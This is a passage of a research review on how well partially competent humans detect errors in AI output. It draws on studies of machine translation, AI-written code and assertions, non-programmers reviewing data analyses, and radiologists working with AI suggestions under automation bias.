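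The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a message in Spanish with an English translation and rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message and said how confident they were. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen the right picture. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors.

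Each visitor met only one of three types of error:

- **Fluency errors without impact** made the English visibly odd, as in "hanging from the aol", but left the right picture easy to choose.
- **Adequacy errors without impact** changed the meaning in smooth or fairly smooth English, but neither picture made the mistake costly.
- **Adequacy errors with impact** changed the meaning in a way that pointed to the wrong picture.

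For example, a message that there were several small screens was translated as "There were several girls in glasses". In the version with impact, the correct picture showed a wall of framed screens and the wrong one showed an audience watching a girl in glasses.

| Level of Spanish | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Chose pictures as accurately when the error was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
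| None (63 people) | No | No | No |
| Some (353) | Yes | No | No |
| High (36) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The people who knew some Spanish could see the original, and many presumably recognised words in it, but this did not help them enough to notice that the meaning had changed. After losing a point because of a misleading translation, visitors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but those who were not proficient still chose badly.

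It is more surprising that visitors who knew no Spanish did not notice the fluency errors, since English speakers had spotted the same errors when Xiao and colleagues tested the sentences beforehand. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these visitors had no idea how to assess the translations, rather than that they believed them. Another possible explanation is the small sample. With 63 people split across three types of error, only about twenty saw each type, so the statistical tests could easily have missed a modest ability to detect the errors.

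Visitors were no less confident in their choice of picture when the translation was misleading. This is a problem for Schwartz's practice, which relies on editors to pass on whatever they are unsure about. But Schwartz's editor had three versions of every sentence, a whole article for context and years of knowledge about its subject, which the visitors lacked. Confidence may be a decent guide for an editor with those advantages, even if it is a poor one for someone judging a single sentence about a museum.

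Several features of the experiment make the exact size of the differences uncertain. Visitors rated their own Spanish, and "some" could mean anything from a few remembered words to halting conversation. Nobody asked them to translate the sentences, so some may have been able to produce a correct version of a message they misjudged. The error types also overlap. "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" counted as a fluency error, but the Spanish said "sticky note", so the meaning had changed too. One of the adequacy errors, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", left out only that the baby was a girl, so people who accepted it were hardly wrong. None of these problems explains why visitors with limited Spanish chose the wrong picture when the translation pointed to it.

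### Subject experts and translators

Organisations that cannot find one person with both subject knowledge and translation expertise have to decide which matters more. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared 16 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computer science that deals with language) with four "Translators", a group drawn from professionals, linguists, students and professors of translation. Both groups edited French machine translations of English research abstracts on natural language processing. Neither group was monolingual, so each had part of the competence the task needed.

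Minder and colleagues then marked the errors in 24 abstracts that both groups had edited and sorted them into errors that alter the content (such as omissions and distortions), errors of language (including grammar, style and specialist terms) and errors caused by the tools. They also recorded what each editor had done to the machine's text.

| What the editors did | Subject experts | Translators |
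|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error, but the result was still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error alone | 68 | 131 |
| Turned something correct into an error | 33 | 26 |

The machine's text contained about 355 errors for each group to correct. The experts left 19% of them unchanged and the Translators 37%, so the detection rates were about 81% and 63% if any change to a wrong passage counts as noticing the error. The experts introduced slightly more errors of their own than the Translators did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

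The groups' errors also differed. After editing, the experts' texts contained an average of 1.6 terminology errors, compared with 2.6 in the Translators' texts. The Translators' texts had more errors in determiners and long noun phrases, and more technical terms replaced with ordinary expressions. The experts' texts had more omissions, awkward phrasing and overly literal translation, and a larger share of their errors affected content. Distorted meanings and wrongly chosen terms were common in both. The subject experts were therefore better at making the French sound like a paper in their field, while the Translators stayed closer to the meaning of the English.

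Minder and colleagues' results do not establish that subject knowledge beats translation skill in general. The experts were encouraged to edit abstracts of their own papers, so many of them knew what the text should say before they read it. Reviewers usually know much less beforehand. There were only four Translators, and a single edit by one of them contained all of the most severe errors that remained. The Translators may also have left some faults alone on purpose, because post-editing guidelines tell translators to make only necessary changes.

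An earlier comparison points the same way but is equally fragile. Temizöz (2013), in *Postediting Machine Translation Output and Its Revision*, had ten engineers and ten professional translators edit a technical text about dismantling old vehicles. The engineers' versions were significantly better when every repetition of an error was penalised and participants with extreme results were excluded. When the groups then revised each other's work, the engineers made larger improvements than the translators, but this difference too was significant only when every repetition counted. This is modest evidence for having the translator edit first and the subject expert second when both are available.

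### When every translation reads well

In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) found that people reacted more strongly to errors of fluency (bad style) than to errors of adequacy (wrong content). This tendency is fairly harmless when the two kinds of error occur together, as they often did when Koehn was writing, because readers can take a muddled sentence as a sign that the translation might be wrong.

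Neural systems weakened the connection between awkward wording and mistranslation. According to Popović, participants in several evaluations reported that smoother output made omissions and mistranslations harder to spot, and a 2019 comparison found that neural systems produced fluent but misleading sentences more often than statistical ones did. Recent output is smoother still. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 12 of 15 readers said they had expected the machine translation to be worse or easier to detect. Some of these readers still complained of choppy or long-winded sentences, but in a novel, choppiness is a fault of style and doesn't necessarily indicate a mistranslation.

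The visitors with some Spanish stand to lose most from this. They could spot errors that made the English look wrong, but missed those that changed only the meaning. If all the remaining errors change only the meaning, these visitors' partial knowledge adds very little. Highly proficient readers can still compare the meanings, and people with no Spanish were apparently not using whether the English looked wrong to find errors.

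Readers of the translations may still be better off, because better systems also make fewer errors. Suppose an old system gets 400 of 1,000 sentences wrong, and a reviewer flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones. About 13% of the sentences the reviewer accepts are then wrong. Now suppose a new system gets only 50 sentences wrong, but its errors read so smoothly that the same reviewer flags just 20% of them, and still 10% of the correct sentences. The error rate among accepted sentences falls to 4.5%, but it would have been only 5% without any review. The reviewer has caught 10 errors and raised 95 false alarms. Accepted translations can therefore improve while review becomes nearly worthless. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments above gave the same reviewers output from both an old system and a current one.

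The remaining errors are not spread evenly, however. For *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists checked 60 English translations of passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Three AI models from 2025, since superseded, produced the translations. The 30 translations from a work of medical theory that scholars had already translated contained 5 critical errors in total. The 30 from a book of drug recipes that had never appeared in English contained 57, and 49 of those were in three of the ten passages taken from that book.

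Rare terms were the main cause of poor translations, and quality fell as a passage's vocabulary became rarer (correlation −0.97). Nine of the 60 translations scored well enough overall to pass but contained at least one critical error, which a reader without Greek would have had little chance of finding. Such a reader could at least learn to distrust a list of obscure plants and minerals more than a page of argument, and send the list to someone who knows Greek even if it reads well.

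## Reviewing code by reading, testing and comparing with a specification

Someone who cannot read a program can still run it and look at its output, whereas a reviewer of a translation who doesn't know the source language has only the translation to go by.

Suppose the housing manager asks an AI system for a small program that takes a list of the households evicted last year and a list of the households that received the subsidy, and returns the households on both, in order and without repeats. A reviewer who knows the programming language and any ready-made functions the code uses can read the code and work out what it does with any pair of lists. Once somebody shows her how to run the program, the manager can test it herself on lists short enough to compare by eye, but she learns nothing about kinds of list that she didn't think to try. Someone can also write a *specification*, a precise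 statement of what the program must do, and compare the code with it. A computer can make that comparison, much as it checks a formal proof, but a person has to judge whether the specification is right.

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), Huang, Mustafin and colleagues asked 25 programmers to repair nine small programs that came with specifications. In a clock program, for example, the hour had to be at least 0 and less than 24. Software then tried to prove, without running the code, that each repair met the specification. Unlike a test, which covers only one input, such a proof covers every possible input.

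Ten of the programmers could also ask an AI model, GPT-4o mini, which is weak by today's standards. They solved fewer tasks than the fifteen who worked without AI, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Some repeatedly tried a plausible repair from the model, saw the proof fail, and asked for another without understanding what was wrong. The check reliably rejected wrong repairs but didn't provide the right one.

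### Beginners reading AI-written code

Beginners often cannot follow AI-written code even when they understand the problem it should solve. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 university students who had taken one programming course. For each of five problems, the students read a description and wrote down what a correct program should return for three inputs. They then read a program by Code Llama, an AI model from 2023, and wrote down what it would return for the same inputs. Half of the programs had a bug, and the researchers reminded the students that the code might be wrong.

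The students got all three outputs right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs. Even when they understood the description, they failed on the code more than half the time. They did significantly worse on programs with bugs.

One problem was to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "ab" and "ca", a correct program returns "ac" and "ba". A buggy version reversed the words again after sorting, so it returns "ca" and "ab". A student who assumes the code is correct will write "ac" and "ba" both times. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once repeated the output they expected from the description when the code would return something else.

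Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. Students who couldn't follow the code may also have given the intended answer because they had no better guess. Eighteen students said the code contained Python features they didn't know, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word.

Predicting the exact output is harder than noticing a bug, so the 32.5% doesn't measure how often students noticed bugs. Half of the students described cases where they thought the code was wrong but couldn't tell what it would return, and ten of them could point to where it departed from the description. Unfamiliar code also caused false alarms. One student thought a function that called itself, which is a standard technique, was a mistake and predicted that the program would crash.

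### Judging statements about the code

Reading code line by line is slow even for professionals. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues for tests and specifications that state what the user wants, which people could review instead of the code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 2026) tested how well people review one kind of statement, the *assertion*, a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false.

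All 86 participants could read Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. In the survey, they saw ten short functions (pieces of code that each do one job), each with a description and an AI-written assertion about its result. They had to assume each function worked and decide whether its assertion was correct, meaning it would never reject a right result.

| | Participants accepted it | Participants rejected it |
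|---|---|---|
| Correct assertions | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| Incorrect assertions | 51.0% | 49.0% |

The hit rate is therefore 49.0% and the false alarm rate 26.1%, which gives:

d′ = z(49.0%) − z(26.1%) = −0.03 − (−0.64) ≈ 0.6

The programmers did better than guessing, but their d′ was only about half that of the teaching experts who judged AI scores for educational videos. If 5% of assertions were wrong and the programmers accepted wrong and correct ones at the same rates as before, 3.5% of the assertions they accepted would still be wrong, and they would have rejected a quarter of the correct ones.

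The gap between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, in order and without repeats. This is the job of the manager's program. With the names changed to fit her case, the faulty assertion is:

`result == sorted([h for h in evicted if h in subsidised and result.count(h) == 1])`

Suppose that last year's evictions were [1, 1, 2], because household 1 lost two homes, and that households 1 and 4 received the subsidy. The right result is [1]. The assertion builds its own list from the evictions and compares it with that result:

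1. The first 1 is on the subsidy list and appears once in the result, so it stays.
2. The second 1 meets the same conditions, so it stays too.
3. Household 2 is not on the subsidy list, so it drops out.

This leaves [1, 1], which does not equal [1], so the assertion stops a program that gave the right answer. The last condition counts how often a household appears in the result, where each one appears only once, so it does not remove repeats, although it looks as if it does. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. Trying the two examples in the function's description would not have revealed the error, because neither has a repeat in the first list.

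Even the correct assertion misses some bugs. It requires every element of the result to be on both lists, in order and without repeats, so a program that always returned an empty result would pass. Participants tended to rate assertions as more complete when they could catch more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18.

Results for single functions are rough because only about 14 people judged each assertion. A high hit rate can also mislead. For a function that deals with brackets, 82% of participants rejected the incorrect assertion and 82% rejected the correct one, so the hit rate doesn't show that they could tell the two apart.

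Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong, so a firm that sent an expert only the cases its reviewers were unsure about would miss most of the errors. The time participants took was slightly more informative. Those who rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted one took 97.

Some assertions came with an AI-written comment explaining them in English. Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that comments would help, but accurate comments made no significant difference compared with no comment. Participants who read comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54% of the time, significantly less often than those who read accurate comments, and felt more confident than those who had no comment. The evidence for this difference in accuracy is fairly weak (p = 0.037, with no correction for the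 number of comparisons).

Years of experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions and use of AI tools did not predict accuracy. Ability may still matter, because the study cannot separate people who could have written a correct assertion from people who could not. Everyone in it could read Python, most had one to ten years of experience, and nobody had to write an assertion. Experience may also matter more for whether people check at all. In a survey of 162 people who program by instructing AI systems, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that non-developers, novices and professionals were similarly aware of the risks, but professionals reported checking the output more consistently.

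Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other developers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. They did best when they could compare the assertion with the description one condition at a time. For example, one developer noticed that an assertion left out the description's requirement that the numbers be integers. They also worked through examples that might break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

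The assertions came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and described single short functions. A newer model would probably write fewer incorrect assertions, but the programmer would still have to follow the logic of the ones that remain.

Full specifications are no easier to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They too did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (correlation 0.28), but translating the symbols into English did not help significantly.

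### Choosing the cases to test

The fault in the assertion about repeats is hard to see in the code but easy to check with an example. If household 1 was evicted twice and received the subsidy, should it appear in the result once or twice? The manager can answer that without knowing any Python, but the hard part for her is thinking to ask it.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for such questions. An AI model writes several versions of a program and a set of possible tests. The tool runs every version on every test and picks the test that comes closest to dividing the versions into two equal groups. It shows the user that test, an input with a proposed output, and asks whether the output is right. It then discards the versions that disagree with the user's answer and repeats the process. In one of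 Lahiri's examples, the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, and one answer from the user settles whether repeats count.

Fifteen programmers tried the tool. According to Lahiri, they judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with it as without it. They also reported less mental effort. The experiment didn't include people who cannot program, although answering the tool's questions takes no programming when the inputs and outputs are simple. The method can also miss a mistake that every version of the code shares, because the versions then give the same output and the tool ranks tests on which they agree last.

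People who choose their own tests may stop too early. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some participants had an editor that continuously displayed the values a program was computing, and others had to run the code themselves. Three people in the second group accepted code that was mostly correct but had a bug, one of them without running it. On a different task, three people in that group, one of whom had also accepted the faulty code, ran out of time before they could tell whether the code worked. Nobody with the live display had either problem, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

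### Errors that reviewers could have found

A reviewer may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it or because they are not looking for it. Two experiments on human-written code distinguish between these explanations.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a program that manages employees' holidays. The program had one of two security flaws. One version pasted whatever the user typed into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command and change what the database did. This flaw, SQL injection, appears in textbooks. The other version accepted a number without checking that it was within limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. After the review, the researchers told the participants that the code had a security flaw,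 without saying which, and let them look again.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers a program with two flaws. When a database command failed, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some developers got no special instructions, while others learned at the start that the researchers were interested in security.

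| Flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (2021) | 65% | 81% |
| Unchecked number (2021) | 21% | 32% |
| Password in a log file (2022) | 3% | 46% |
| MD5 (2022) | 21% | 61% |

The 2021 figures with a prompt count everyone who found the flaw on either look. The 2022 figures compare different people. Across both 2022 flaws, the odds of finding one (times found divided by times missed) were about eight times as high among developers the researchers told to focus on security.

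Many reviewers therefore knew enough to find these flaws but did not use that knowledge. The clearest case is the password in the log file, which only one of 33 developers found without a prompt. But 60 of the 146 people in the 2021 experiment missed the flaw even after the warning, 45 of them in the version with the unchecked number. They cited lack of attention as well as lack of knowledge, and eight had mistaken another bug for the security flaw. A warning thus prevents only some failures of attention, and the remaining misses do not measure ability alone.

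Giving reviewers a checklist did not help significantly more than just telling them to look for security problems. In the 2022 experiment, one group got a checklist of 22 general questions, and another got one with seven questions that all applied to the code. A checklist can direct reviewers to the line that names MD5, but they still have to know that MD5 is weak. One developer who had a checklist said afterwards, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

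Both experiments counted only whether reviewers found the planted flaws. Reviewers told to look for security problems may also object more often to sound code, so their higher hit rates do not establish a higher d′. However, reviewers had to identify the actual flaw, which is difficult to do by objecting at random.

### Data analyses in plain language

Participants in the studies of assertions and formal rules knew that their task was to find errors, so the lack of a prompt to look for them cannot explain the results. The same is true of an experiment that Virk and Liu (2025) report in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. Its ten participants were much like the housing manager. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and used data in their jobs, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. They reviewed eight AI analyses of a television maker's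 sales without seeing the code, using a plain-language explanation of each that the researchers had checked against the code. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best received a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

The participants found no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Many of the flaws took no technical knowledge to see:

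- Asked for the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200, the AI tested only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed.
- Asked why sales peaked on certain dates, it ignored holidays. Most participants missed this, though they worked in marketing or sales.
- Asked how to maximise sales, it treated a competitor's online advertising as something the company could set.

The marketing staff noticed explicit faults more often than omissions. For example, none of them named the factors that the AI should have added to its data before predicting sales. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, developers could spot a missing condition because the description listed what the assertion should contain. The marketing staff had no such list, so they had to think of the missing factors themselves.

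Some of the participants' objections were also mistaken. One participant thought the AI should have used more of the data to test its model than to build it, the reverse of normal practice. Every analysis contained at least one flaw, so the study could not measure how often participants would object to a flawless one.

Virk and Liu then tried to make the AI's choices easier to see. Eighteen new participants reviewed explanations divided into clear steps, half of which also listed two alternatives to each choice. With the steps alone, 8 of 9 people noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with 5 of 10 in the original format and 4 of 9 when the steps also listed alternatives. Groups this small could differ by that much through chance. Clearer steps made no substantial difference for the other flaws. Participants who saw alternatives caught more flaws on four of the eight tasks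 and fewer on three others, where the alternatives were often too technical for them to assess.

Reading the explanation of her report carefully may therefore not be enough for the manager, even for the parts that concern housing. Several of Virk and Liu's participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. This fits the case for tests, since a person who cannot judge a method may still recognise an absurd result.

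### Conventions that the code does not show

Someone who knows only programming cannot detect some errors in code. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, planted bugs in short functions and had AI models review them. The first set contained textbook bugs, such as getting leap years wrong at the turn of a century, and Claude found all of them every time. Later sets contained code whose only fault was that it broke a convention of some field, and the share of bugs found ranged from 0% to 100%.

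One function for processing hospital diagnoses allowed a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, to be the principal diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid. Four AI models reviewed the function five times each, and none of the 20 reviews caught the mistake. Jets must carry 30 minutes of reserve fuel and piston aircraft 45, but another function swapped the two figures. All five reviews by Google's Gemini caught the swap, while all five by Claude defended the swapped figures as the correct rule.

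Zietsman's first attempt at such a set was flawed because the descriptions of the functions stated the conventions. The AI reviewer only had to compare each function with its description. Zietsman replaced the descriptions with neutral ones and ran the reviews again. One function calculated interest rates by a method that bond markets do not use. In all five reviews, the reviewer called the method correct and instead raised a concern about the order of the data.

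Tests written in advance caught every bug in all three sets, as expected, since whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Each set had only five functions, and all the reviewers were AI models that newer ones have since replaced. The main point hardly depends on the numbers, however. When code is consistent and does something reasonable, only knowledge from outside the code can show that it is wrong.

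A partially competent reviewer may have that knowledge. A hospital clerk who assigns diagnosis codes every day could reject a record that lists a fall as the principal diagnosis, even if she doesn't know Python. But Virk and Liu's participants often failed to apply what they knew about marketing when they read about an unfamiliar method. The clerk would therefore probably do better with sample records than with an explanation of the program, though neither study tested this.

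A specification helps only if its author knows what the department counts as an eviction. Suppose a household moves out after a court orders its eviction but before the bailiffs arrive. If the department counts that as an eviction but the specification leaves it out, the program can match the specification and still give the minister the wrong number. The manager could find the mistake by running the program on one such household, if she thinks to test that case.

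## Radiology second reads and AI suggestions

A scan contains most of what a radiologist needs to reach a diagnosis, and reading one often takes less than a minute. She can therefore make an *independent second read*, in which she forms her own judgement before she sees the AI system's answer. She can also look at the AI's answer first and decide whether to accept it. The housing manager can only do the second with her regression, because she cannot produce her own answer to compare it with. Researchers can measure how well radiologists do alone and how much of that ability they still use when the AI answers first.

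Radiologists measure their work by *sensitivity*, the share of people with a disease whom the reader flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people whom the reader clears. Both describe how well readers find disease rather than how well they find AI errors. But a reader who flags a cancer that the AI missed has also caught an AI error.

### Double reading in breast screening

Double reading is standard in breast screening throughout Europe, according to the Radiological Society of North America's article *Trained Radiographers May Be a Solution for the Radiologist Shortage*. Two people examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If the two readers disagree, in England a third reader or a small group decides.

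A second reader is useful because readers miss different cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 women. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers, who did not know what the first had decided, added 82. The share of women recalled rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

Some screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of this in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records of 1.1 million women in England. Second readers were somewhat more likely to go along with a decision to recall a woman if they could see it, disagreeing 33.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% when it was hidden. Seeing a decision not to recall made almost no difference. Cooper and colleagues found no clear effect of seeing the first decision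 on the number of cancers detected. Most centres used only one of the two arrangements, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

They also cite a Dutch study in which double reading found 83% of cancers when the second read was independent and 76% when it was not. The radiologists switched between the two methods every month, which makes the comparison fairer. But nobody arbitrated disagreements, so the result may not apply to England.

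### Radiographers as readers

Radiographers take the images and are not doctors. England's screening programme has used some of them as readers since the 1990s. They complete extensive postgraduate training and must then meet the same quality standards as radiologists. Every reader must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

*Performance of radiologists and radiographers in double reading mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers over a year in which they read 1.4 million mammograms. It also compared readers by experience, regardless of profession.

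| | Radiologists | Radiographers | 5 years' experience or less | More than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 7.84 | 7.53 | 7.71 | 7.75 |
| Women recalled | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.1% | 16.1% | 14.9% | 17.5% |

None of the differences between the professions was statistically significant. Experienced readers found about as many cancers as newer ones but recalled significantly fewer women. The study counted only the cancers that readers found, so it doesn't give their sensitivity.

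These radiographers were trained to produce the reading themselves, so they are not partially competent reviewers. Their results suggest, however, that someone can learn one narrow task to a professional standard without the rest of the profession's education. An organisation that needs people to check one kind of AI output may therefore not need fully qualified experts, if it is willing to pay to train reviewers and continuously measure their work.

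Radiographers in a Dutch programme had less uniform preparation. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009) studied 21 of them, with screening experience ranging from one month to ten years. Pairs of radiographers read 106,093 mammograms, and radiologists then read the same images without knowing the radiographers' opinions. The researchers used these readings to calculate how different teams would have performed.

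| Team | Sensitivity | Women referred |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 63.9% | 1.24% |
| Two radiologists | 68.6% | 1.36% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers | 75.2% | 1.96% |

The last team refers every woman whom the radiologist or the radiographers flag. Compared with one radiologist, it would have found 87 more cancers and referred about 760 more women. Its d′, a measure of how well a team tells cancer from healthy tissue, rises only from about 2.8 to 2.9, so most of the gain comes from a greater readiness to refer. That can still be worthwhile in screening, where a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary test.

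### Twelve wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) tested what happens when radiologists see an AI's answer before giving their own. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. With each mammogram, they saw a category suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

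| Group | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists averaged 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years of experience, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the most experienced group had only five radiologists and the other two had eleven each.

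These percentages give rough hit and false alarm rates, where a hit is rejecting a wrong suggestion and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one. When the suggestion was correct, the inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 20.3% of the time, which is their false alarm rate. When it was wrong, they gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, so their hit rate was at least 19.8%. It may have been higher, because some may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. At that minimum, they were no more likely to reject a wrong suggestion than a correct one. The very experienced group had a hit rate of at least 45.5% and a false alarm rate of 17.7%, which gives a d′ of at least 0.8.

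The radiologists never rated a mammogram without a suggestion, so the 80% includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave them and may not reflect how well they would do alone. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions led to far worse ratings than correct ones. Without an unaided baseline, it can't show how many of the mammograms they got wrong they could have rated correctly on their own.

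### The same readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) provides that baseline. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The AI had missed 14 of the cancers. The median reader found 71% of these cancers alone but only 39% with the AI.

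These readers could usually get the right answer for these cancers themselves, yet they failed to catch most of the ones the AI missed. So being able to do the work does not guarantee that a reviewer will catch an error in it. In the two-by-two table of the ideal test, many of these misses belong in the cell for errors within the reviewer's own ability.

The AI also wrongly marked 14 healthy women, but readers did better with it on these cases. The median reader correctly cleared 21% of them alone and 39% with the AI. Readers therefore flagged fewer women with the AI in both sets of cases. Everyone read without the AI first, so they may simply have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. The AI also gave each mark a score out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. In one normal mammogram reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance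 on mammography*, the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, and only two did with the AI.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports the same mixture of gains and losses with many more images but only three radiologists. The radiologists double-read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and did so again with AI at least six weeks later. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so they became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. But they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI, and found only 16 that they had missed before.

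The radiologists were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than when they saw distinctive specks of calcium. They also worked faster, taking 13 seconds per double-read mammogram instead of 21. Requiring radiologists to finish their own read before seeing the AI's would probably help them catch some of the missed cancers, but it would give up much of the time saved.

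### False alarms and omissions

Readers can examine and dismiss an AI system's mark on healthy tissue, but a cancer the system misses has no mark, so they have to search the whole image to find it. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the AI had missed (0.44, compared with 0.47 without AI). In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib interprets this as reduced search effort, though the difference is small.

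In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists acted as second readers, reviewing mammograms of 220 women on which either an AI system or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. They corrected 193 of the first reader's 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed (38%). Some of those cancers were presumably hard for anyone to see, and nobody measured how many the second readers would have found alone.

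The second readers were suspicious of the AI. Their odds of overturning a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI rather than a person, mainly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. They also made better decisions when told who had read first. Teams with an AI as first reader were still right slightly less often overall (80.8%, compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

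### Where experience helped

Three small experiments compared people at different stages of training. In each of them, the AI's errors misled the less experienced more.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. The radiologists read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans had at least one false AI finding.

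In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants gave their own diagnosis, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and then the AI's diagnosis. The AI was wrong about 9 of the 21 examinations.

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Ten were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that either agreed with expert opinion or differed from it by at least 33 percentage points.

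| Experiment | Comparison | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm scans | Certain that a false finding was no aneurysm: alone, then with AI | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Arm and hand X-rays | Correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong: before, then after seeing it | 59% → 49% | 69% → 64% |
| Written breast cases | Correct recommendation: with right advice, then with wrong advice | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |

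The aneurysm figures compare three beginners, who had worked in radiology for a year or less, with three specialists who had at least eight years of experience. The figure for three radiologists with experience between these two groups fell from 60% to 47%, which was not statistically significant. The beginners also gained the most from the AI, finding 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with it. Without the AI, they would have avoided its false findings but missed more aneurysms.

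In the X-ray experiment, the drops may have been smaller because participants had already committed to an answer before seeing the AI output. But the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and each person saw only three examinations, often on a phone. Before seeing any AI output, participants were only 52% accurate across all the images, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. Many of them therefore had no correct answer to abandon when they saw the AI output.

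The trainee doctors rated their confidence in each AI estimate. The advanced group gave right estimates a median of 5 out of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1. The early group gave medians of 4 and 3, so they seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, yet they recommended the right treatment or follow-up less than half the time. The experiment had no condition without AI advice, so it cannot show how the early group would have done alone.

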